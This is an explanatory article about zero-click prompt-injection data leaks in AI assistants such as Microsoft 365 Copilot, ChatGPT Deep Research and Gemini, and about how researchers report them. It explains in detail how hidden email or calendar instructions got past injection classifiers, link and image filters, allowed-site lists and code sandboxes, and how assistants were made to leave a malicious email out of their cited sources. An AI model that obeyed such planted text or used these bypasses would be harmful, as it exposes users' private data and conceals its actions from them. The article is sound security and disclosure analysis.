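# Zero-click data leaks in AI assistants and how they are reported

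## What a zero-click data leak is and how security flaws get reported

A zero-click data leak is a security flaw in an AI assistant that lets an outsider obtain a user's private data without the user clicking or approving anything. An AI assistant here means software in which a language model answers requests using a person's mail, files or other accounts, and sometimes acts on them. One example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Outlook, Word and Teams. Usually, the attacker sends the victim an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the assistant later reads the email while handling one of the victim's requests, it follows those instructions and moves private data to a place the attacker can read, a step security researchers call exfiltration.

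The public learns about these leaks mainly from outside researchers, who look for them, report them to the company that makes the product (the vendor), and publish their findings after the vendor fixes the flaw.

### How an assistant answers a request

Microsoft's training material describes how Copilot answers a prompt that a user types in an app. Copilot first finds relevant material and adds it to the prompt, a step Microsoft calls grounding. The material can come from the user's emails, files, chats and meetings, from the web, or from attachments, according to Microsoft's *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt*. The expanded prompt then goes to the language model. Copilot runs security and compliance checks on the model's response, sometimes looks up more data, and returns the result to the app.

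A model's context is all the text it processes when it answers. A user who asks for a summary of the week's mail may type about eight words, but the context may also hold several thousand words written by colleagues, customers and strangers.

Copilot reads only what the user has permission to read. This stops a junior employee from using Copilot to browse the payroll, but it does little against an outsider's email, because any instruction in the email takes effect with the victim's permissions.

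### Why a model can obey a sentence in an email

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. The user's request and the retrieved emails arrive in the same sequence, "glued together", as the software developer Simon Willison put it in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

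Older software was vulnerable to a similar attack called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database can't run the input. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models don't separate data from instructions, so programmers may never be able to fix the weakness completely.

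Developers label each part of the context with its role, such as the user's words or material fetched by a tool. They train the model to rank these roles, so that it uses a fetched web page to inform its answer but doesn't follow instructions in it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the labels determine which role the model internally assigns to a piece of text. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each label in turn and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. They then ran the classifier on an ordinary conversation about gardening that included stretches of the model's own reasoning, and found that how the text sounded outweighed its label. On average, the classifier gave those stretches an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels,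 and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's words.

The same mechanism may lead a model to treat a sentence in an email as the user's request because it reads like one. Ye and colleagues studied 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent send out private data. The success rate was 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles and 70% where it measured the most.

Models don't always obey hidden instructions, though. When the same researchers hid a plain fake command in a web page, one model obeyed it 26% of the time and the others they tried obeyed it 0 to 2% of the time. Vendors also use injection classifiers, which are filters that try to detect hidden instructions before the model acts on them. Microsoft's is called XPIA, short for cross-prompt injection attack. These filters make an attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can keep rewording the instructions.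 Willison points out that catching 95% of attacks would be a failing grade in web security, and David C warns against any product whose seller claims it can stop these attacks completely.

### An invented example

Maria buys parts for a small manufacturer, and her AI assistant can read her email. A stranger emails her a plausible note about delivery times. Further down, in white text on a white background, the stranger has hidden instructions for the assistant to find a contract price elsewhere in her email and end its answer with a picture whose web address contains that price.

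Maria never opens the message. The next morning she asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail. It fetches fourteen emails, including the stranger's, and puts them in the context with her request. The model writes a decent summary, but it also follows the instructions in the hidden paragraph and adds the picture. Her chat window loads pictures automatically, so it sends a request to the picture's address on the stranger's server, and the server's log now contains the price. Maria sees the summary, perhaps with a broken-image icon underneath.

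The hidden paragraph is an indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in content that the assistant reads, which the model then follows. In a direct injection, the user types the trick into the chatbot. Willison, who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to say what its maker forbids. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the vendor, whereas the injection in Maria's case revealed her employer's price to a stranger.

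### The three conditions for a leak

Willison gave the standard account of when this can happen. The assistant must have access to private data, take in content that outsiders control, and have some way to send information out, which is the exit channel. He called this combination the "lethal trifecta". In Maria's case the three parts were her mailbox, the stranger's email and the self-loading picture. If any one had been missing, the price would not have leaked. An assistant that read only her colleagues' mail would not have processed the hidden paragraph, and a chat window that refused pictures from unknown addresses would have sent nothing to the stranger's server.

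An assistant that handles email already meets two of the conditions, since an inbox holds private data and anyone who knows the address can write to it. The remaining condition is a way to send data out. Willison lists fourteen products or features in which he had seen this kind of attack, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025, and adds three more from the weeks before he wrote. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route used to send data out.

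Such a fix blocks the reported attack, but the model is still just as likely to follow a stranger's instructions. Any feature that can call a web service, load an image or show the user a link can also carry data out, so a researcher who finds one route blocked can look for another. Users who connect tools from different makers to one assistant are in an even worse position, because they may create all three conditions themselves, and no single vendor can then remove one.

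David C describes the assistant as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with wide privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he argues that with language models they can only limit what the deputy can do. If an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, he adds, the task may not suit a language model.

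### Zero-click and one-click

A data leak is zero-click if the victim only has to use the product normally, and one-click if the victim must also take one action, usually opening a link. A single detail of how the assistant's answer is displayed can determine which kind it is. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of a Copilot flaw, describes the same attack in both forms. When Copilot's answer contained a link, the data left only if the user clicked it. When the answer contained an image instead, the user's app fetched the image's address automatically, which sent the data without a click.

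In a "zero-click" data leak, the victim may still have to use the assistant. Reddy and Gujral assume a victim who "will at least occasionally invoke Copilot" in normal work, for instance to summarise recent emails. Researchers at Cato AI Labs published three other Copilot flaws, together called ReLeak, on 3 December 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the victim did not have to open the malicious email, click a link or approve an action, but Copilot did have to process the email as part of a normal request.

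The seriousness of a zero-click flaw depends partly on which ordinary request triggers it. Many people ask their assistant to "summarise my unread mail" every morning, and that request covers whatever has arrived. A leak that depends on the user asking about one particular supplier will happen far less often, because the assistant would not normally retrieve the malicious email otherwise. Both are zero-click by the definition, so a useful report states which request triggers the leak.

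### From a paper in 2023 to phishing emails in 2026

Prompt injection began as something users did to chatbots directly. In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues showed in *Not what you've signed up for* that an outsider with no access to a system could attack its users by planting instructions in material the system was likely to retrieve. They demonstrated this on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, using web page text that human visitors could not see. They also anticipated the case of Maria, listing among other threats attacks on personal assistants that read emails containing instructions, access personal data and send messages accordingly, without human involvement.

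Over the following years, other researchers confirmed this on one product after another. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists 36 incidents and studies of attacks on language-model applications between February 2023 and January 2026. Three date from 2023, twelve from 2024 and twenty-one from 2025 and the first weeks of 2026. The list is a selection of prominent cases, so the rise may be partly due to more people looking for attacks. It includes leaks from Slack's assistant and from Copilot, both in August 2024, which are hard to reconcile with Reddy and Gujral's statement that such attacks were largely theoretical before EchoLeak in June 2025.

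Most of these were demonstrations by researchers, but criminals have since adopted the technique, at least in part. In October 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that contained a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the assistant. The hidden text could make the assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent, making the reader more likely to open it and click. The campaign still needed a click, and Barracuda did not say how widespread it was. Cato said it knew of no customers affected by ReLeak.

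### How a flaw gets reported

The person who discovers a flaw is called the finder. *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, by CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of flaws, divides the process into six phases in a settled order: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published advice to vendors on most of these phases in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, which it wrote with the National Security Agency and the national cyber centres of Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

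The finder reports the flaw to the vendor, normally with a proof of concept, which demonstrates that someone can exploit it. CISA and its partners advise vendors to reply within two or three business days and to keep these reports out of the customer-support queue, where staff may overlook or undervalue them. The vendor then does a first sorting, called triage, into valid, invalid and urgent reports. If the report passes triage, the vendor develops a fix. The agencies suggest letting the finder check the fix before release and searching the product for other flaws of the same class.

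The flaw should then receive a CVE, the public identifier and record for a known vulnerability. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities issue CVEs, and a vendor can apply to become one. The record should include a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with the standard CVSS formula. Finally, the vendor posts an advisory, and the finder often publishes a technical account.

In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw reports it privately and publishes the details after a fix or on an agreed date. Full disclosure means publishing the details without waiting, which makes the flaw a zero-day, a flaw that is public or exploited before a fix exists.

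Vendors of installed software have to tell customers about a flaw so that they update, but when an AI assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can fix it there without customers doing anything. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak this way in May 2025, four months after the report and a month before anyone published it. A vendor could then make a silent fix, meaning a repair without a public notice, a CVE or credit to the finder, and few customers would notice. CISA and its partners ask vendors not to do this.

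Three arrangements govern how the finder of a flaw and the vendor deal with each other. The first is a disclosure policy, the vendor's published rules on what outsiders may test and report, and how. It lists the products and kinds of flaw the vendor accepts reports about (the scope), forbidden acts such as copying or deleting data, and how long the vendor expects to need. US federal civilian agencies must have one, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires one from suppliers operating in the EU.

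A bug bounty program pays for valid reports of security flaws. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* requires federal agencies to publish vulnerability disclosure policies but leaves bounties optional. The software industry association BSA notes that bounty terms typically require researchers to withhold publication until the vendor has released a fix.

Safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Researchers want it because testing someone else's system can break anti-hacking laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In sample wording from CISA and its partners, the vendor "will consider your research to be authorized" if the researcher made a good-faith effort to follow the policy. Third parties can still sue, in which case the vendor promises only to make the authorisation known.

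A finder who gets no answer from a vendor can turn to a coordinator, such as CERT/CC or CISA, which passes the report on and helps the two sides agree on publication. Even a coordinator can be hard to reach about its own flaws. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that Guillaume Valadon, of the security company GitGuardian, found CISA's own cloud access keys in a public code repository. Nine notification emails went unanswered. He tried the contractor, then CISA's reporting platform, which handles flaws in other organisations' products. The agency learned of the problem in May 2026, when a journalist called. CISA admitted that its reporting channels "were not well defined" and published its advice to vendors two months later.

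## Tracing a leak step by step: EchoLeak and ReLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

When a test secret turns up in a server log, the finder has shown that the assistant leaks. The vendor also needs to know which parts of the product let the secret through, so the finder traces the leak back to the email that started it by answering four questions. How did the attacker's text get into the context? What private data could the assistant read? How did the data get out? What did the user have to do? The first three answers show where the product meets Willison's three conditions, and the fourth shows whether the leak was zero-click.

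EchoLeak and ReLeak, both in Microsoft 365 Copilot, suit a step-by-step trace because the same team found them, eighteen months apart. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the first flaw, now recorded as CVE-2025-32711. Ravia headed the team, which in June 2025 was Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security. Cato Networks bought Aim in September 2025, and the team became Cato AI Labs. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes the team's second case.

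Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder and chief technology officer, told Fortune (2025) that he and his colleagues found EchoLeak after spending about three months reverse engineering Copilot. He called EchoLeak the AI-agent equivalent of a "zero click" attack on a mobile phone.

### How the EchoLeak email reached the model

Only an organisation's employees can use its Copilot, so an outside attacker could not prompt it directly. But anyone could email an employee, and Copilot searches the employee's mailbox through Microsoft Graph, the interface to a customer's Microsoft 365 data. It searches OneDrive files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats the same way, so it might retrieve a stranger's email just as it might retrieve an internal document.

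An email has no effect until Copilot retrieves it during grounding. This approach is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Ravia explains the problem this posed by assuming a common RAG design, though he notes that Copilot may work differently. In that design, a program called an embedder converts each passage of text into a long list of numbers, which act as coordinates. Passages with similar meanings get nearby coordinates. The system converts the user's question in the same way and fetches the passages closest to it.

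With that design, a short email about delivery times occupies one spot, and only a question on a similar subject will retrieve it. An attacker could study the victim and guess what they tend to ask, but Ravia says this gives a poor retrieval rate. His team wanted to match many different questions, which an attacker can do by sending many emails or one very long email that the system cuts into pieces with separate coordinates. The team calls this technique RAG spraying. They used one long email, divided it into guides to different everyday workplace subjects, and repeated the same instructions in each. In their tests, Copilot retrieved the email when they asked about various topics, but Ravia doesn't say how often.

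The team had first considered a subtler method. If someone swaps a few letters in a sentence for symbols or adds random characters, a language model can still understand it, but an embedder may place it far from the original. In the team's tests on an OpenAI embedder, the similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall to 0.7, where 1 means identical. Two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science, scored higher. An attacker could in principle use such changes to scatter copies of one message across the coordinate space. The team dropped the idea because they did not know which embedder Copilot used and so could not aim the copies.

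Ravia writes that the attack did not rely on specific user behaviour. The victim could ask any question close enough to one of the email's sections for Copilot to fetch the email. A finder tracing a similar leak should therefore record both the questions that led Copilot to fetch the email and those that didn't.

### Four barriers, and why each one failed

Copilot had defences at several points between the email and the attacker's server. Reddy and Gujral list the same sequence of bypasses in their case study.

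The first defense, the XPIA injection classifier, should have stopped the email before it reached the model. Ravia's team got past it by wording the email's instructions as though they were for the recipient, with no mention of AI, assistants or Copilot. Much ordinary business mail gives the recipient instructions, so a filter strict enough to block this email would also block a lot of mail that people need. Ravia attributes the weakness to training data, since injections can take any subject, tone or language and good collections of real ones are scarce. He calls detection "inherently difficult (though not completely unattainable)".

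Once the instructions reached the model, the team needed a way to get data out. Their first idea was a link, so the instructions told Copilot to end its answer with one pointing to a server the attacker controlled and to put the most sensitive item from its context at the end of the address.

Copilot also had a defence against this, which removed links to outside websites from its answers before the user could click them. The model writes links in Markdown, a simple notation that the app converts into formatted text. Usually the address directly follows the words the user will click, but in the reference style it appears elsewhere in the text under a label. Copilot's filter removed links in the usual form but missed those in the reference style, which the app still turned into working links. Security engineers know this kind of failure from older software, where two programs read the same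 text by different rules and an attacker writes something that only one of them recognises.

Because the link still needed a click, the team had Copilot write an image instead. Copilot's filter also removed outside images, but as with links, it missed those written in Markdown's reference style.

The browser then refused to load the picture. A web page's content security policy can include a list of sites from which the browser may load images. Microsoft had given Copilot's page such a list, so that the browser would not contact an unknown server even if an image address got past the filter. Ravia prints the list, which has about thirty distinct entries. Nearly all are Microsoft's own services, including SharePoint, Teams and Bing.

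A list like this protects users only if no site on it will forward requests elsewhere. Ravia's team therefore searched the permitted sites for a service that would fetch an outside address. The service had to do this on its own server, because a browser expecting an image would not run a script or follow a redirection. SharePoint's function for embedding outside content worked, but only if the victim had signed in to SharePoint and accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, which few people would do for an unfamiliar site.

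Teams had a similar service that required no invitation. Copilot's answer contained an image whose address pointed to this service and included a second address, which pointed to the attacker's server and ended in the secret. The browser sent the request because Teams was on the list. The Teams service then fetched the second address, which sent the secret to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

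The link and SharePoint versions belong in the trace even though the finished attack used neither. Both got past the same classifier and Markdown filter, and if the vendor hears only about the Teams version, it may leave the other two unfixed.

The email also told its supposed recipient never to mention it, and Copilot left the email out of the sources for its answer. The victim therefore had no sign that a stranger's message had shaped the reply. For the same reason, a finder can't use an answer's listed sources to establish what was in the context.

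### What Copilot could read, and the idea of a scope violation

EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's context when it answered. Ravia lists the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from Microsoft Graph, and details loaded at the start of a conversation, such as the names of the user and the organisation. An attacker could therefore get much more from someone who had spent the morning asking Copilot about a planned acquisition than from a colleague who had just opened a new chat.

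Ravia calls the central failure an "LLM (large language model) scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. In EchoLeak, the untrusted source was an outside email, and the trusted data was all the internal data in the same context. He argues that this breaks the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system should have access only to what its job requires. An email from outside the company should have no power over the company's files. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that reaches protected resources through a more privileged one, which is the confused deputy problem that David C described.

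Ravia grants that indirect prompt injection is the best existing label for the flaw, but he wants a narrower term because narrower terms have helped engineers before. Programmers had long known about buffer overflows, in which a program writes more data than a piece of memory can hold. The more specific idea of a stack overflow, which happens in the memory that keeps track of running functions, led to a specific defence. The program places a known value in that memory and checks whether it has changed. Ravia hopes for a similar defence for AI assistants. It would watch for outside text steering the model towards inside data, without having to decide whether an email looks malicious.

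The phrase "without the user's explicit consent" is hard to apply. Suppose a customer emails to ask whether an order has shipped, and an employee asks Copilot to draft a reply. Copilot has to look up the order in internal records because an outsider's email mentioned it, which is what the employee wants. Until the draft is ready, information flows much as it does in EchoLeak. To tell the two cases apart, a guard would have to infer what the employee had agreed to from a request such as "answer this for me", or else check where the data was going. Aim also had a commercial reason to promote the term, since Ravia recommends the company's own guard against scope violations in the same article.

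Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reported at the time that the finders called EchoLeak the first zero-click AI vulnerability ever discovered. Willison's short post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, which borrows the finders' title, called it "an extended variant" of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's claim is narrower than the headline. He says that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the chatbot at the malicious material or allowed only restricted data to escape, and that EchoLeak had neither limitation. The two views are compatible, since EchoLeak followed a familiar pattern but removed the conditions that had made it easy to dismiss.

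### ReLeak: the same way in

The team changed its method for ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them on Copilot, a form of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

All three ReLeak attacks began with a malicious email. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Copilot refused the researchers' instructions when they were phrased as a direct command but followed them when they were phrased as a business requirement. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, an Italian news report, likewise describes instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Microsoft's XPIA protections did not stop the attacks.

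This is close to the trick that got past the classifier in 2025, when the EchoLeak email passed as instructions to a colleague. It also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that how a passage sounds can matter more than its label. Text that sounds like work is hard to filter in an office assistant, because so does nearly everything the assistant should read.

ReLeak put more of the victim's data at risk than EchoLeak, at least as the finders describe the two cases. Ravia's account of EchoLeak concerns data already in Copilot's context. In ReLeak, the attacker's instructions made Copilot retrieve confidential information, and it could use any emails, documents and financial records that the victim had permission to open. The victim's own question therefore matters less, because the attacker's text can send Copilot to look for something else.

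### ReLeak: three ways out

Copilot could send the data out through an image, a generated document or its own code interpreter. Each route worked on its own. An attacker could also combine them, although the researchers did not demonstrate all three together.

**An image fetched by Bing.** Copilot put the confidential information into the address of an image in its answer. The user's browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, then sent a request containing the data to the attacker's server. In EchoLeak, the Teams service made the equivalent request.

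Another attack that year had already used Bing as a relay. In June 2026 the data-security company Varonis published SearchLeak, a one-click flaw in Copilot's search. TechRadar quoted Varonis's researchers as saying "Bing becomes an unwitting exfiltration proxy". They classed the fault as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to send a request for them. The list of permitted sites did not stop the attack because it included Bing, as did the list Ravia had printed a year earlier. Microsoft patched SearchLeak in June, but Cato reported its own findings between 29 July and 20 August, so the patch evidently left some way of using Bing as a relay.

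SearchLeak also exposed a timing problem in how Copilot cleaned its answers. Copilot shows an answer as the model writes it, and Varonis found that the browser fetched an image as soon as it appeared in the unfinished answer. Copilot's guardrail turned the image into harmless text only once the answer was complete, after the request had been sent. To a finder who looks only at the finished answer, the guardrail would appear to have worked. To trace such a leak, the finder has to record when the answer finished and compare that with the time of the request in the server log.

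Copilot can create files for the user. In this attack, it created one containing a link with confidential data in its address and saved it to OneDrive or SharePoint. A Microsoft background service then processed the file and visited the link, which sent the data to the attacker's server. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

The victim never had to open the file. Punto Informatico notes that the service could visit the link after the chat had ended. Pravda.ru is a less reliable outlet, but its *Ваш рабочий ИИ молча пересылает секреты* is the only one of these reports to give a delay, which it puts at one to eight minutes. A finder who ends the test as soon as Copilot replies could therefore wrongly record that the attack failed. Protections on the displayed answer would not stop this kind of leak, because the browser's list governs only what the browser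 loads, and here one of Microsoft's servers made the request.

With its code interpreter, Copilot can write and run Python code, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. The code runs in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from everything else. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. But the researchers found ways round this restriction, and code that Copilot ran sent confidential data straight to an outside server without using an image or a link.

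Earlier in the year, the data-security company Rubrik had also broken out of the sandbox, with an attack called ChatMate. It reported the attack to Microsoft in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed the problem on its servers in April. Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出* explains that Copilot's code sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine hosting it did. A flaw in the software that runs such sandboxes on Microsoft's cloud let the code get out. ChatMate then opened a two-way channel through which the attacker could type requests, such as one for every document containing a password, and read the answers from the victim's Copilot.

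ChatMate required the victim to upload a malicious document, whereas the ReLeak email only had to arrive and come up in a normal request. Both cases show that the finder of a leak has to test whether a barrier works as the vendor's documentation describes. Ori Lahav of Rubrik told reporters that the sandbox had exposed more to attack than necessary.

In every zero-click route described here, from Teams in 2025 to the code interpreter in 2026, the last request came from a machine that Microsoft ran. A company watching its employees' network traffic would have seen connections to Microsoft, as expected from people using Microsoft 365.

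### The two cases compared

| Question | EchoLeak (2025) | ReLeak (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How did the text get in? | One long email, cut into sections on many workplace subjects so that varied questions would fetch it. Its instructions seemed meant for the human recipient, and the classifier missed them. | An email with hidden instructions phrased as a business requirement. Copilot refused a direct command, but XPIA did not stop the rephrased version. |
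| What could the assistant read? | Anything in its context: the chat history, material fetched for the user's request, and names loaded in advance. | Emails, documents and other data open to the victim, which the instructions could make Copilot retrieve. |
| How did the data get out? | In an image address written in a form the filter missed. The browser sent it to a permitted Teams service, which contacted the attacker's server. | By any of three routes: an image address that Bing fetched, a link in a generated file that Microsoft's background service visited, or code that got round the sandbox's network block. |
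| What did the user have to do? | Ask Copilot a question close enough to one of the email's sections. | Make a normal request that led Copilot to process the email. |

The biggest change between the two reports was in how data could leave Copilot. EchoLeak's routes out all relied on a link or picture in the displayed answer, where Microsoft's defences were concentrated. Two of ReLeak's three routes bypassed the displayed answer, one through a saved file and the other through running code. File creation and code execution are useful features, but each added a way for a request to leave Microsoft's systems. The researchers wrote that as Copilot gains more ways to act, "that familiar weakness gains more ways out".

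Microsoft fixed the flaws researchers reported, and it closed the last ReLeak route on 15 November 2026, within sixteen weeks of Cato's first report. Ravia writes that, according to Microsoft, EchoLeak affected no customers.

The entry route barely changed from EchoLeak to ReLeak. A stranger could still put text into Copilot's context by sending an email, and the model still could not reliably tell that text from a legitimate instruction. In both attacks, instructions worded as ordinary work got past the classifier, and the victim only had to use Copilot normally.

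Infosecurity Magazine quotes the Cato researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems and so gains from that judgement, but the evidence supports it on how attacks get into the assistant. The evidence is weaker for the defences as a whole, because a count of successful attacks does not measure how hard each one was. The number of attempts each attack needed would be more informative. AI agents can write and test a great many prompts, so an attacker may succeed even if a filter stops most of them.

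## Recognising the same flaw in other AI assistants

Radware, a network-security company, found a data leak in ChatGPT in June 2025 and published its failed attempts along with the successful one. Its report, *ShadowLeak*, therefore gives a better idea than the Copilot reports of how much work such an attack takes. The same four tracing questions apply to this leak and to those other researchers found in Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and another part of ChatGPT. The answers differ most on what the victim had to do, which press reports often get wrong.

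### ShadowLeak: the request came from OpenAI's servers

Radware attacked Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends five to thirty minutes reading web pages and documents before it writes a report. Users can also connect it to Gmail so that it reads their mail. The attacker's instructions arrived in an email, which in Radware's example looked like a follow-up about a company restructuring. The instructions, which could be invisible to a human reader, told the agent to find an employee's name and home address in the inbox and open a URL containing both.

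Plain instructions to send the data out failed because the agent recognised them as malicious. A version claiming that the user had asked for the transfer also failed. When the agent flagged a web address as suspicious, the researchers saw it search for the address online instead of opening it. They then asked the agent about its capabilities and learned that it had a tool for opening web pages directly. Instructions that named this tool sometimes worked. Telling the agent to keep retrying helped, although it sometimes opened the page without attaching the data.

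The agent still would not put a readable name and home address into a web address. The researchers got past that by telling it to encode the details first, supposedly for security. The model encoded them before passing the request to the tool, so any check at the tool received only a string of meaningless characters. Radware reports a 100% success rate for this version in repeated tests, but not how many tests it ran.

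EchoLeak relied on the victim's browser to load an image, but in ShadowLeak OpenAI's servers opened the attacker's page, without involving the victim's device or showing anything on the user's screen. Radware saw no equivalent of the browser's list of permitted sites to limit where those servers could connect. Radware says the same method would work through other services that Deep Research can connect to, such as Google Drive and Outlook, but it demonstrated it only with Gmail.

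Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click* reported that the attack needed no user interaction at any stage. But Radware's own list of steps includes waiting for the user to start a Deep Research task on their email, and the user must already have connected Gmail and allowed web browsing. The attack still counts as zero-click because all of this is ordinary use. Radware's shorter advisory, *ShadowLeak* (2025), uses the term in that sense, saying that "ordinary assistant tasks" set off the leak. However, people probably ask for a research report on their inbox much less often than for a summary of unread mail.

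OpenAI received Radware's report on 18 June 2025 through the bounty platform Bugcrowd, fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on 3 September. In September Radware also reported a way to bypass ChatGPT's restrictions on the web addresses it opens, and OpenAI blocked the bypass on 16 December, according to BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT connectors to steal data*.

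### Gemini: instructions in the title of a meeting

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) demonstrates 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants, all carried out on the researchers' own accounts. The researchers put instructions for Gemini in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared file. When the user asked something like "what are my next events?", Gemini read the titles, including the instructions.

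The victim's calendar settings determine whether a stranger's invitation gets that far. They can admit invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. The researchers assume that most people never change the default. They add that a spouse, a boss or a former friend would count as a known sender anyway.

Gemini divides its work among components called agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices, and a coordinating model decides which to use. Google let only the coordinator start an agent, and kept each agent's working context private. These rules should have stopped a malicious calendar entry from affecting anything but the calendar. But the coordinator has to see each agent's output, and the calendar agent's output included meeting titles. In several of the attacks, the title contained an instruction for Gemini to do nothing until the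 user typed a common reply such as "thanks". When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the week's meetings, the coordinator opened the windows or switched on the boiler.

The researchers used the victim's phone to get data out. On Android, Gemini could open other apps, so the instructions made it open the browser at an address the attacker controlled. Another version of the attack joined a Zoom meeting and streamed video of the victim.

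The researchers considered calling the attack one-click, because the victim has to ask about meetings or mail, or zero-click, because people do so several times a day. They settled on "1/2-click". But asking about one's calendar and saying thanks are both ordinary use, so these attacks are zero-click.

Their risk ratings show how little the choice of label matters compared with the choice of trigger. Nassi and colleagues adapted a method from car security that combines the impact of an attack with its likelihood. Impact is the worst of the financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. Nearly all the attacks scored the same:

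- equipment, 3 (a laptop or phone)
- expertise, 2 (a computer science graduate)
- window of opportunity, 3 (any time)
- knowledge of the target, 2 (an email address)
- preparation, 3 (under a day)
- user interaction, 2 (a frequent request)

The likelihood scores average 2.5, which counts as "very likely" because that band begins at 2.4. The method treats stolen emails as critical privacy damage, so a very likely attack that steals them gets the highest rating, Critical. If the same attack were scored as needing no interaction, the average would rise to 2.67 and the rating would stay the same. If the trigger were a request that users seldom make, the average would drop to 2.33, which would lower the likelihood to "likely" and the rating to Very High.

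The researchers rated 73% of the threats High or Critical, and estimated that defences could reduce the risk to between Very Low and Medium. Their likelihood score measures how easily someone could mount an attack, not how often attacks will happen.

Google asked for 90 days after receiving the report in February 2025, then added user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better injection classifiers. In its statement, Google called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed them working on a live product.

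Calendar invitations remained a way to attack AI assistants. In January 2026, the company Miggo Security disclosed that an invitation could make Gemini leak private meeting data through Google Calendar itself, according to a Hacker News report reposted in gcp-lopo's *2026-01-20 AI创业新闻* (2026). Google does not expect to fix indirect prompt injection (IPI) permanently. "IPI is not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on," wrote Gavish (2026) in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*.

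### ChatGPT's code containers: a shared store as the exit

ChatGPT runs code in a container, an isolated environment set up for that session. OpenAI gave the containers no direct internet access, but because code often needs extra software packages, it let the containers fetch these from an internal store. In September 2026 the security company Check Point reported that this store connected containers that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

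TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains the gap. Containers belonging to different accounts could not contact each other, but all of them could reach the store. Items there could carry short notes, called properties, which containers could both read and write. Check Point wrote a note from one account's container and read it from another's moments later, splitting up data too large for a single note. The researchers compared the store to "a shared clipboard".

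An attacker could therefore leave a task in the store, have the victim's session carry it out, and collect the result from his own ChatGPT account. In the demonstration, ChatGPT read the victim's connected Gmail account and passed the contents on while answering an unrelated question. The attacker needed no server of his own, so a finder who looked only for a test secret in a server log would have missed the leak.

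This leak required the victim to act, so it was not zero-click. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026) lists three ways for the attacker's first instruction to reach the victim's session. The victim could paste a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation containing the instruction, or use a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT configured by someone else) with the instruction in its settings. After that, one ordinary message set off the hidden task. Opening a shared conversation is like opening a link, so that route is one-click. Pasting a stranger's prompt requires more of the victim, who performs a direct injection on the attacker's behalf.

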